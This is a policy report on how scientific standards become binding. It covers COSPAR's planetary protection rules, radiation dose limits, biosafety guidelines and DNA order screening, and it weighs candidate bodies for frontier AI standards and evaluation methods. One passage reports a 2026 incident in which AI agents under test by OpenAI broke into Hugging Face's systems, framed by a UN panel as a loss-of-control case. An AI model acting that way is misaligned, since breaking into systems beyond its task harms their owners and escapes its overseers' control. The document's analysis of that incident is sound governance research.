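The United Kingdom has brought COSPAR's policy much closer to being a licence condition. British companies need an operator licence for their space activities, under the Space Industry Act 2018 if they operate from the UK and the Outer Space Act 1986 if they operate abroad. The 1986 act already allowed the government to set conditions that prevent "the contamination of outer space", but it lacked a standard for judging whether a company had done enough.

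The UK Space Agency's *Technical framework for implementing planetary protection requirements* (2025) covers any licensed mission that plans to encounter another world. The operator should follow COSPAR's policy and explain how it will do so, and the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's space regulator, assesses whether the operator follows it. The framework recommends the European technical standard that ESA uses, but a company may choose another method if it can show that it meets COSPAR's requirements.

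A Planetary Protection Advisory Panel can advise the UK regulator on a mission's category and requirements, so the regulator does not have to judge the biology alone. The panel's members come from universities, industry, the space agency and the regulator itself. This partly avoids the mismatch in the United States, where the experts and the regulators work for different agencies. The UK's representative on COSPAR's panel also reports to COSPAR on how British missions have complied.

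The framework is still guidance, and it uses "should" more often than "must". But the body that assesses compliance also issues the licence, so a company that ignored the framework would risk being refused one. That risk gives COSPAR's text a force it lacks in an FAA payload review.

Nobody yet knows how firmly the regulator will apply it. According to the UK Space Agency's *Protecting our Planet* (2026), by March 2026 the advisory panel had received its first planetary protection plan from a British company and was giving feedback to the regulator. The plan is for a lunar mission, and COSPAR asks lunar missions mainly for information, so this case will test the procedure more than the regulator's willingness to impose a costly requirement.

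The UK Space Agency also claims to have changed COSPAR's policy. It reports that its advisory panel complained about unclear wording on lunar missions and pushed for rules that focus on outcomes, and that "substantive changes" in the 2026 edition were a direct result. The claim is plausible, because the advisory panel's chair, the astrobiologist Karen Olsson-Francis, also sits on COSPAR's panel. But the agency funds the advisory panel, and the agency does not identify the changed passages or explain how it knows that British pressure caused the changes. Other agencies, including NASA, also wanted rules based on outcomes. The part of the claim about unclear wording is easier to believe, because a regulator that has to judge companies against a text soon notices its ambiguities.

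Some other countries have written the treaty's language into their own space laws. Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016 refers to Article IX and makes preventing harmful contamination, including of the Moon and other worlds, a condition for permission to operate a spacecraft. Austria's Outer Space Act of 2011 bars space objects from containing dangerous substances that may cause harmful contamination of outer space. Neither act names COSPAR, so each country's authorities must decide how to measure contamination. A company could look for a country with lenient rules, although launching from abroad may bring in a second regulator, as it did for Beresheet.

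### Do strict rules block commerce?

Some supporters of commercial spaceflight think planetary protection is an obstacle to using space at all. USC's *Humanity Can’t Afford to Keep Space Pristine*, an opinion article, argues that the strictest advocates of planetary protection treat the solar system as a nature preserve for scientists and their robotic probes. It contrasts this with the resources that companies might bring back and the growth that might follow. The 2019 NASA review board raised the milder concern that the rules might constrain innovation, and asked whether the basic cost of compliance could make missions with small, cheap spacecraft unaffordable.

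The evidence on lunar missions is against the objection. In 2018 the National Academies found that the policy at the time required no significant action beyond documentation and an inventory of organic materials for the "vast majority" of private missions under way or planned. COSPAR has since reduced the inventory for most of the lunar surface. The remaining reporting may annoy companies, but it does not stop a mission.

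Moon Express suffered less from the rule itself than from its lack of clarity, since no agency could tell Richards how to get permission. In 2020 the National Academies similarly warned that continued disagreement over the treaty created uncertainty for companies. A licensing system with a known standard could therefore help commerce, if it was quick and the standard was reasonable.

The objection is much stronger for Mars. Compliance costs far more there, and a company delivering cargo would get little for the money beyond permission to fly. One possible compromise is to confine settlers to "exploration zones" and keep the rest of the planet clean, but researchers first need to know how far contaminants would travel from a zone.

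Companies have had little part in working out such compromises. COSPAR lets them attend its meetings and join as Associated Supporters, but as of August 2017 only nine had joined, two each from the United States and China and five from Europe. The National Academies attributed this mainly to how few companies had yet planned missions that raised contamination concerns. A company that goes to Mars on its own will probably face rules that the space agencies helped to write and it did not.

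## Have other scientific bodies' standards become binding?

Limits on radiation exposure, the US rules for genetic engineering and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA all began as voluntary standards, and governments have since given each of them some legal force. Radiation limits bind companies most firmly, because most countries have put them into law. The other two depend mainly on conditions attached to research grants, which don't apply to companies that neither take public money nor sell to people who do.

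### Radiation dose limits

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), founded in 1928, is a private body of radiation specialists that belongs to no government and has no power of enforcement. Its best-known recommendations are two annual dose limits, which the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation safety professionals, gives as 20 millisieverts (mSv) for workers and 1 mSv for the public. The worker limit is an average over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The millisievert measures a dose by the harm it may do to the body.

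The ICRP chose limits that rule out the direct injuries high doses cause and keep the chance of cancer low. It assumes that every additional dose, however small, raises the chance of cancer in proportion (the linear no-threshold model), so its limits cannot reduce that chance to zero. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same model and calculates that 1 mSv a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, according to Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* Someone therefore has to judge how much extra risk is acceptable, and the ICRP openly weighs social and economic considerations alongside the science. COSPAR's study group made a similar compromise in 1964, when it chose a degree of sterility that would still let missions fly.

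The limits become binding in four steps:

1. The ICRP publishes a recommendation.
2. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, includes the limits in its safety standards.
3. Governments write limits into national law. Members of the European Union have to do so under a 2013 directive.
4. National regulators enforce the law through licences, so a hospital or power company that wants to use radioactive material must keep within the limits.

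In a 2005 draft, the ICRP reported that international safety standards and the laws of nearly all countries had adopted its 1990 limits. ICRP (2007) left those limits unchanged. They bind private operators as well as public laboratories.

Governments can still choose a different number. The NRC allows workers 50 mSv a year, while the US Energy Department allows its own workers 20 mSv. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, the ICRP also relaxes its limits for informed volunteers on urgent rescues and for people who care for patients treated with radioactive substances, and it adds protection for pregnant workers. Without the exception for rescues, emergency services would sometimes have to break the rule, which would probably weaken it.

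In 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider two of the ICRP's main ideas: the linear no-threshold model and the principle that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the limits. On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep the dose limits, with operators taking more rigorous precautions as doses approached them (NRC, 2026). The proposed rule would also let some workers exceed certain annual limits if they stay within multi-year limits.

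The NRC, however, refused to name a dose below which radiation is safe. The president had told it to consider the idea, but it found too little scientific support, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) quotes the NRC's conclusion that the linear model remains "the most appropriate". The Energy Department went further and dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, partly to reduce economic and operational burdens, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

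The numerical limits therefore survived an unsympathetic government better than the open-ended duty did. One reason may be that "reasonably achievable" is easier to dispute than 50 mSv. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported for the Associated Press that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters the commission was "just removing the ambiguity". Another is that the limits cost operators little, since most nuclear workers receive far less than 50 mSv a year, whereas ALARA obliges operators to keep reducing doses. Nieh expected little change at existing large reactors but thought that companies building smaller ones could move faster. The NRC took comments until 31 August and does not appear to have issued a final rule.

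### Asilomar, the NIH guidelines and biosafety levels

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk.

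The meeting had no authority over anyone, but in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that adopted the same approach. The guidelines set containment requirements and call on research institutions to form biosafety committees (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

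The guidelines became binding because NIH made them a condition of its grants. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, including projects that someone else pays for. They do not bind companies that take no NIH money. Congress considered bills in the late 1970s to cover industry but passed none.

Drug companies generally said they would follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily, though they objected to a ten-litre limit on cultures and to disclosing commercial secrets. NIH later set up a voluntary scheme that protected those secrets. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all its laboratories, but Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, still opened laboratories there in the early 1980s. NIH also repeatedly relaxed the guidelines as biologists gained experience and the early fears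 faded, which gave companies less reason to resist.

Biosafety levels also match containment to risk. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and Level 4 is for deadly pathogens that often have no treatment. Each level combines equipment, such as air filters or full-body suits, with working practices. The AI developer Anthropic modelled its "AI safety levels" on this system.

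NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish the manual that describes the levels. The manual is only guidance, but institutions require their staff to follow it, often because their funders expect them to. Anyone who holds the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the government calls select agents, needs federal authorisation, and under the regulations laboratories should consider the manual when they write their safety plans. These rules apply to companies as well as universities.

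NIH is now replacing the 1976 guidelines. It began a review in September 2025, crediting them with establishing the biosafety framework for much of today's research (NIH, 2025). In August 2026 it published a draft policy for comment, which would extend its oversight to biohazards in general, according to the training provider CITI Program. As part of the review, NIH asked in *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026) whether it or an institution's own committee should approve lowering containment from Level 2 to Level 1. The draft is still an NIH policy, so companies without NIH money would presumably remain outside it.

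### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In 2002, scientists in New York showed they could build infectious poliovirus this way, without starting from live virus. In 2006, a reporter from *The Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

Gene synthesis companies, not a scientific academy, wrote the main standard for screening orders. Seven firms formed a consortium in 2006 to prevent misuse and lobby for sensible regulation, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 two large firms, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed fully automatic screening against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would continually update. This was faster and cheaper than having experts review suspicious orders, but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two firms withdrew the proposal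 within months.

That November both firms joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which adopted a stricter protocol. Members compare each order with databases of known sequences. If the software finds a possible match with a dangerous pathogen or toxin, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it or ask for more information about the customer. Members also check who their customers are and keep records for eight years. In the IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founders claimed to have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

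The large firms had good commercial reasons to screen, since a disaster traced to mail-order DNA could ruin the whole industry. But screening became relatively more expensive as the price of DNA steadily fell, because experts still had to review the matches, so a firm that skipped screening could undercut one that did not. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists cost among the main barriers to adoption. Membership of the consortium was also a limited guarantee of screening, because companies had to show they could screen when they joined but were not retested afterwards (*Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2022).

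A test published in 2024 exposed some of the weaknesses. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their colleagues ordered disguised fragments from which a skilled biologist could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply them. Twelve of the companies were IGSC members. The IGSC called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from people linked to prominent MIT laboratories. The objection is fair because screening is supposed to let legitimate researchers buy what they need. The test reveals less about what an unknown customer could obtain, but it suggests that many companies relied heavily on a customer's reputation.

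US government guidance on screening nucleic acid synthesis orders was voluntary from 2010. In 2006 a federal advisory board had recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but the White House did not adopt the idea until 2024. ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the rule as a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. It was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it within about three months. No replacement appeared for a year and a half, and Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were unsure which rules applied in the meantime.

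The new policy came out on 5 November 2026 and will be fully in force by October 2027. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains, researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
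- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that the old system relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, whereas NIST will now set standards and test the screening services. This may be the policy's most important change.

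But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and NIST's part in it depends on money that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on a report in *Science*, quotes further objections from two biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the 2024 test, warned that someone could order fragments shorter than 50 units from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines and that laboratories already own many older ones.

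The larger American suppliers want a law that covers the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this kind of industry support as relatively rare. The suppliers probably want a law because competing with firms that do not screen costs them money. The paper also warns that regulation could entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers, but neither has become law. The European Union is considering mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and may adopt it in 2027. British guidance is still voluntary.

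Even the American funding rule could affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a reason to meet the rule's conditions. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already take part in the IGSC. Full coverage is still some way off, though. The funder Sentinel Bio hopes that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

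### How the cases compare with COSPAR

| | COSPAR's policy | Radiation dose limits | Recombinant DNA guidelines and biosafety levels | DNA order screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Scientists and space agency nominees | Private body of radiation specialists | Biologists, then US health agencies | DNA suppliers, then US agencies |
| Measurable quantity | Spores on a lander, or chance of contamination | Dose in mSv per year | No single number; a containment level for each kind of work | Match between an order and a dangerous sequence |
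| Legal hook | Agency orders and contracts; in Britain, guidance for licences | National law and licences | Grant conditions; some local laws and pathogen rules | Grant conditions, fully in force in October 2027 |
| Who pays for compliance | Space agencies, from mission budgets | Licensed operators | Laboratories, often from public grants | Suppliers, who may pass the cost on to customers |
| Private firms | Bound only through a contract or licence | Bound like any other operator | Mostly voluntary at first | Must screen to sell to federally funded researchers |

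In all four cases, the standard gained force when it was adopted by an organisation that already controlled something people needed, such as a grant or a licence. The bodies that wrote the standards never acquired powers of their own. This explains why the standards bind some private firms more than others. A licence requirement reaches everyone who wants to do the regulated activity, while a grant condition reaches only those who want the grant or want to do business with grant-holders.

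The standards also gave officials something to check. It did not have to be a number, since an inspector can see whether a laboratory has the right air filters. But when DNA suppliers vouched for their own screening, buyers had little way to tell a careful company from a careless one.

The groups that wrote these standards usually had their own reasons to want a rule. Early radiologists were among the first people injured by X-rays, the biologists at Asilomar worked with the bacteria they were worried about, and COSPAR's scientists wanted clean data from Mars. DNA suppliers feared for their reputations, but that motive is weaker for small, little-known firms.

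Timing may matter as well, though four cases are too few to prove it. The ICRP predates the nuclear power industry, COSPAR's limits predate private space missions, and NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, the year the biotechnology company Genentech was founded. Companies that entered these fields later found a standard already in place. The DNA suppliers were already competing on price when they wrote their standard, and commercial pressure has strained it the most.

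These cases were also selected from the successes. People remember Asilomar because its recommendations took hold, while standards that nobody adopted are mostly forgotten, so the cases cannot show how often a scientific body's standard becomes binding. Many failed standards may have met the same conditions. The DNA suppliers' first consortium had expert members, addressed a recognised danger and had worked out a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders, but it still faded away. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have required DNA suppliers to get state certification and fined those that did not. A technology industry group argued that this was a matter for the federal government, and the bill was withdrawn before a floor vote.

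## Which scientific bodies could set standards for frontier AI?

Several organisations could in principle do for frontier AI what COSPAR does for spacecraft, but as of late 2026 none of them publishes capability thresholds that governments and developers have agreed to follow. Two international panels of scientists are allowed to summarise evidence but not to write rules. A network of government institutes has begun to write common testing methods. Independent evaluators and the developers' own association also publish guidance, but no government has committed to following it.

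### Two panels that summarise evidence

The International AI Safety Report is a regular scientific review of general-purpose AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Countries at the 2023 AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, asked for it. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, and the secretariat works inside the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

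More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which does not endorse any particular policy. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), introducing the report, write that these experts "collectively had full discretion over the report's content". Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the report's advisory panel. The panel, which includes a representative from China, gave only technical feedback.

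The report recommends that developers layer several kinds of protection, and it highlights capability evaluations and incident reporting. This is advice, the weakest of the five degrees of force a standard can have. The report contains no requirements that a developer could comply with or breach.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task and a more formal mandate. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus optional shorter briefs, and cannot cover military AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

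The Secretary-General chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to how the UN had selected it. Ukraine abstained because one member is Russian. Two American and two Chinese experts sit on the panel, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction, has rejected it. By contrast, the United States helped to write COSPAR's first limits and was already applying similar ones.

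Funding could also become a problem. The UN pays for the panel's staff support out of existing budgets, and the resolution invites voluntary contributions from states, foundations and companies. The UN must make these contributions public. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in its session that begins in September 2027.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven subjects that include the economy, security and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it published a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal,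 the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, three conditions that researchers had warned about. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

The most reusable part of the brief may be its definition of loss of control. The UN Scientific Panel on AI uses the term for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI that acts on its own. Definitions can shape policy even when their writers may not prescribe anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the preliminary report defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, and expects policymakers to copy the omission. COSPAR gained influence in a similar way, by deciding what "harmful contamination" meant. But governments had already promised to avoid such contamination, and they have made no comparable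 promise about loss of control.

Critics have also questioned the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose work it assesses. A conflict of interest does not by itself disqualify a scientific body, and COSPAR openly gives seats to the agencies its guidelines address. But ties through a donor are harder to trace than a COSPAR member's job at an agency.

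### The government institutes and their network

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, including Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both had "Safety" in their names until 2025. Their international network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Governments appoint and pay the people who do the network's work.

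The members agreed on the new name in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a refocus on long-term priorities. The change also narrowed the network's apparent purpose from making AI safe to measuring it well.

In July 2026 the network completed its first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This is the closest thing to an international evaluation standard that any of the candidates has produced. It tells outside evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure, choose tests that measure it, score every model by the same criteria and record each change they make. It also explains how to get the best performance from a model, since a badly worded prompt can hide an ability.

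The guidance, though, covers only tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out the deliberate probing of safeguards, tests of how models behave as agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of what a model is inclined to do. Those tests are the most relevant to questions such as whether a model could break into a company's network or help someone make a weapon. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the network has described how to run tests but not which results would be unacceptable, whereas COSPAR sets a limit on spores as well as a method for counting them.

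The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The published plan does not mention thresholds. It is too early to know how widely evaluators will use the first text.

The network's joint work does not always include every member. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and six other members took part. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists all of the network's current members as participants except the United States.

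### Independent evaluators and the developers' forum

METR is a nonprofit research group in California that measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. It chooses its own staff, depends mainly on donations and has traditionally not charged developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. It has no mandate from any government, so it can recommend whatever it likes. In 2023, when it was still part of another nonprofit, it promoted the idea that developers should commit in advance to stronger safeguards when their models reach given levels of capability, and developers' safety frameworks now follow that pattern.

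METR, a small private group, has also published an example protocol for evaluating AI agents, which it wrote on its own initiative. In the network's guidance, ten governments' institutes refer evaluators to this protocol for some of the questions that the guidance leaves out. NASA similarly used COSPAR's categories, but it made them mandatory for its staff, whereas the reference in the network's guidance doesn't make METR's protocol mandatory.

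Other evaluators are trying to set rules for their own profession. After the heads of several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their companies, more than 100 people signed an open letter in September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks every frontier developer to admit more than one evaluation organisation. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, and that no developer own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it or make its pay depend on its findings.

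These conditions resemble the rules that separate NASA's planetary protection officer from the managers whose spacecraft the officer checks. The conditions would make a test result more believable, but they don't specify what result is acceptable. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that companies' promised access produces useful results.

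The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the member companies fund it. It has published papers on how to write a safety framework, how to set thresholds and how to test models for biological and cyber risks. These papers describe good practice but let each developer choose its own thresholds. Among the earlier cases, the Forum most resembles the consortium of DNA suppliers, whose members went further by agreeing to screen orders under a common protocol.

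### How the candidates compare with COSPAR

COSPAR is a nongovernmental body led by scientists, and the agencies that fly the missions have seats on its panel. None of the AI bodies has all three features and is also tasked with writing requirements.

| Body | Nongovernmental? | Do independent scientists lead it? | Do those who would apply the rules have seats? | What does it write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
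| COSPAR's panel | Yes | Yes | Yes, space agencies | Voluntary requirements |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Yes | Governments advise; developers have no seats | Summaries of evidence |
| UN scientific panel | No | Yes | No; members serve as individuals | Summaries of evidence |
| Network of institutes | No | No, government staff do | Governments only | Testing methods |
| METR | Yes | Yes | No | Test results and protocols |
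| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No, developers do | Yes, developers | Guidance for developers |

One difficulty in copying COSPAR is that a space agency both flies the spacecraft and belongs to a state that has promised to avoid harmful contamination. When NASA's representative on the panel accepts a guideline, NASA can write it into its own orders. In AI, private companies build the models, while governments make promises to one another. A panel would need both groups to agree, and government staff could not commit a company to anything without a law or a contract.

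### The case for government institutes, and the reply

Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that government institutes are well placed to help write standards for frontier AI. They have technical experts and the credibility of the state, already work with one another across borders, and can bring together companies and researchers in their own countries.

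Fort contrasts the institutes with the usual route, a joint committee of two private standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, in which each national delegation has an equal vote. The committee acts on its members' proposals rather than setting its own agenda, normally revises a standard every five years, and sells most of its standards. The institutes could work faster and publish for free.

Government staff with security clearances can also handle sensitive test material more easily than an open committee of academics. COSPAR loses nothing by publishing its methods for counting spores. But the questions in a test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon may themselves be dangerous, and a published test may end up in the data on which developers train the next model. The Canadian institute has therefore proposed that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods but withhold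 the sensitive material.

Institutes belong to governments, which have other aims. NIST (2026) states that CAISI, the U.S. institute, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of institutes. A British or Japanese official would probably do the same less publicly. The network dropped "safety" from its name barely a year after it was founded, which shows how quickly priorities can shift. An institute can also close or change direction after an election, and the standards it maintained might then be dropped.

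Membership is a further weakness. COSPAR was useful during the Cold War because American and Soviet scientists could agree there on the same numbers. Chinese developers would have little reason to follow a standard that American allies wrote without China, and American companies could complain that it held back only them. Fort recognises the problem, rating a group of like-minded governments high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy.

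Independent scientists are also subject to politics. Governments nominated or approved the members of both scientific panels, and the UN vote shows how readily a government may object to a panel's membership. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) describes a fragile balance between governments' desire for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence, which an institution must maintain to keep its authority.

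COSPAR's mixed panel doesn't fully support either side. Its rule that no agency can supply the chair is probably the part most worth copying. An AI panel could give seats to the institutes, and perhaps to developers, but keep the chair and final approval with scientists who work for neither. That would keep the institutes' expertise and access to secrets while making it harder for one government to steer the text. It would not prevent the kind of influence NASA had over COSPAR, which came mostly from doing more of the research than anyone else. CAISI already seems to have some of this influence, since the network's guidance builds on a draft CAISI wrote.

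### What became of the proposals for new institutions

Researchers proposed new international bodies well before most of the present ones existed. In July 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out four models. Two of them, a partnership to spread access to AI and a joint research project on safety, had little to do with rules. The other two divided between them what COSPAR does alone:

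- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help countries to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its models included the UN agency for civil aviation and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

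The commission more or less exists, since the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both do its work. Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. According to the paper, such a commission would have little settled science to draw on and would have to resist politicisation, which the UN panel has already faced. Nobody has created the governance organisation. According to the paper, it would struggle to keep its standards up to date with fast-moving technology and to persuade countries to join.

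A month later, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, offered an answer to the question of why countries would join. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work in four steps:

1. Countries agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI developers.
2. Each country's own regulator applies the standards to the companies on its territory, so that no foreign inspector needs to see their secrets.
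3. The organisation checks whether the country's oversight meets the standards, and certifies it if so.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

To stay certified, a country would have to put the trade restrictions into its own laws. This reverses the usual problem with international enforcement, in which each country hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing a violator. COSPAR has never had a penalty like this.

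The scheme has two weak points. It would work only if the largest markets joined, since losing access to a small market would do a country little harm. It also assumes that countries can agree on the minimum standards. Someone would have to write them before the organisation could start work, and a scientific body could do this.

Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to start the process, with the structure agreed within six months of the summit. The Bletchley summit took place that November and led to the safety report, but no country has since set up a certifying organisation. In September 2026, however, twenty countries and the EU asked the UN for an AI watchdog that could verify compliance, while OpenAI promoted a rival US-led plan, according to Linford's *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (2026), a newsletter that summarises press reports. Neither the United States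 nor China was among the twenty.

Later proposals gave the work to existing institutes. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged the network to seek consensus on safety-relevant practices, and suggested safety frameworks as a subject because nobody agreed on what a framework had to contain. Fort thought that a group of like-minded governments would be the best place to agree on safety thresholds, and that a group including China should begin with less sensitive matters, such as incident response plans. Two years later, the network has written about how to run automated tests, perhaps because that was the easiest subject for its members to agree on.

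### Thresholds without a duty, and a duty without thresholds

The main thing frontier AI lacks is a body that writes thresholds defining a duty governments have already accepted. COSPAR can do this for space exploration because governments accepted such a duty in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty.

Developers set most of the existing thresholds for frontier AI themselves. No treaty obliges governments to keep dangerous models under control, as Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges them to avoid contaminating Mars. European Union law places duties on developers, and a code of practice spells them out, but governments outside the EU have not bound themselves to these rules.

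A scientific body could publish safety thresholds for frontier AI now and let governments decide later what to do with them, just as COSPAR's first numerical limits on contamination came before the Outer Space Treaty. The body could draw on developers' safety frameworks, as COSPAR drew on NASA's practice. COSPAR's parent, now the International Science Council, could in principle set up an AI committee without any government's permission. But NASA had its own reason to follow the early limits, since contamination could ruin its experiments, and the committee would have to find developers with an equally good reason to follow its thresholds.

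Governments could instead agree on a general duty first and leave scientists to define it. The UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance might lead to such an agreement. It meets in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs are to hold talks between governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. If governments agreed on a duty in those talks, the UN's scientific panel would be the obvious body to define it, but the General Assembly would first have to change the panel's mandate, which forbids it to prescribe anything.

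## Could AI evaluations be standardised as the contamination categories were?

A scientific body could probably standardise how evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities. Turning the results into categories would be much harder, because AI has no good equivalent of the spore count. Evaluation scores depend heavily on how much effort goes into the test, and most developers' thresholds are descriptions, so no score can determine whether a model has crossed them.

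### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Britain's AISI explains its main set of cyber tests in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Its procedure is a good example of the general method:

1. **Choose the tasks.** Each task asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on their estimates for the rest.
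2. **Draw out the ability.** Evaluators give the model tools, instructions and a scaffold, the software that lets it act step by step. They also set a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million per task.
3. **Score the results.** AISI converts success rates into a time horizon, the length of task, in expert working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.
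4. **Compare the score with a capability threshold.** The developer usually does this itself, with help from experts.

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards for such tests to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them.

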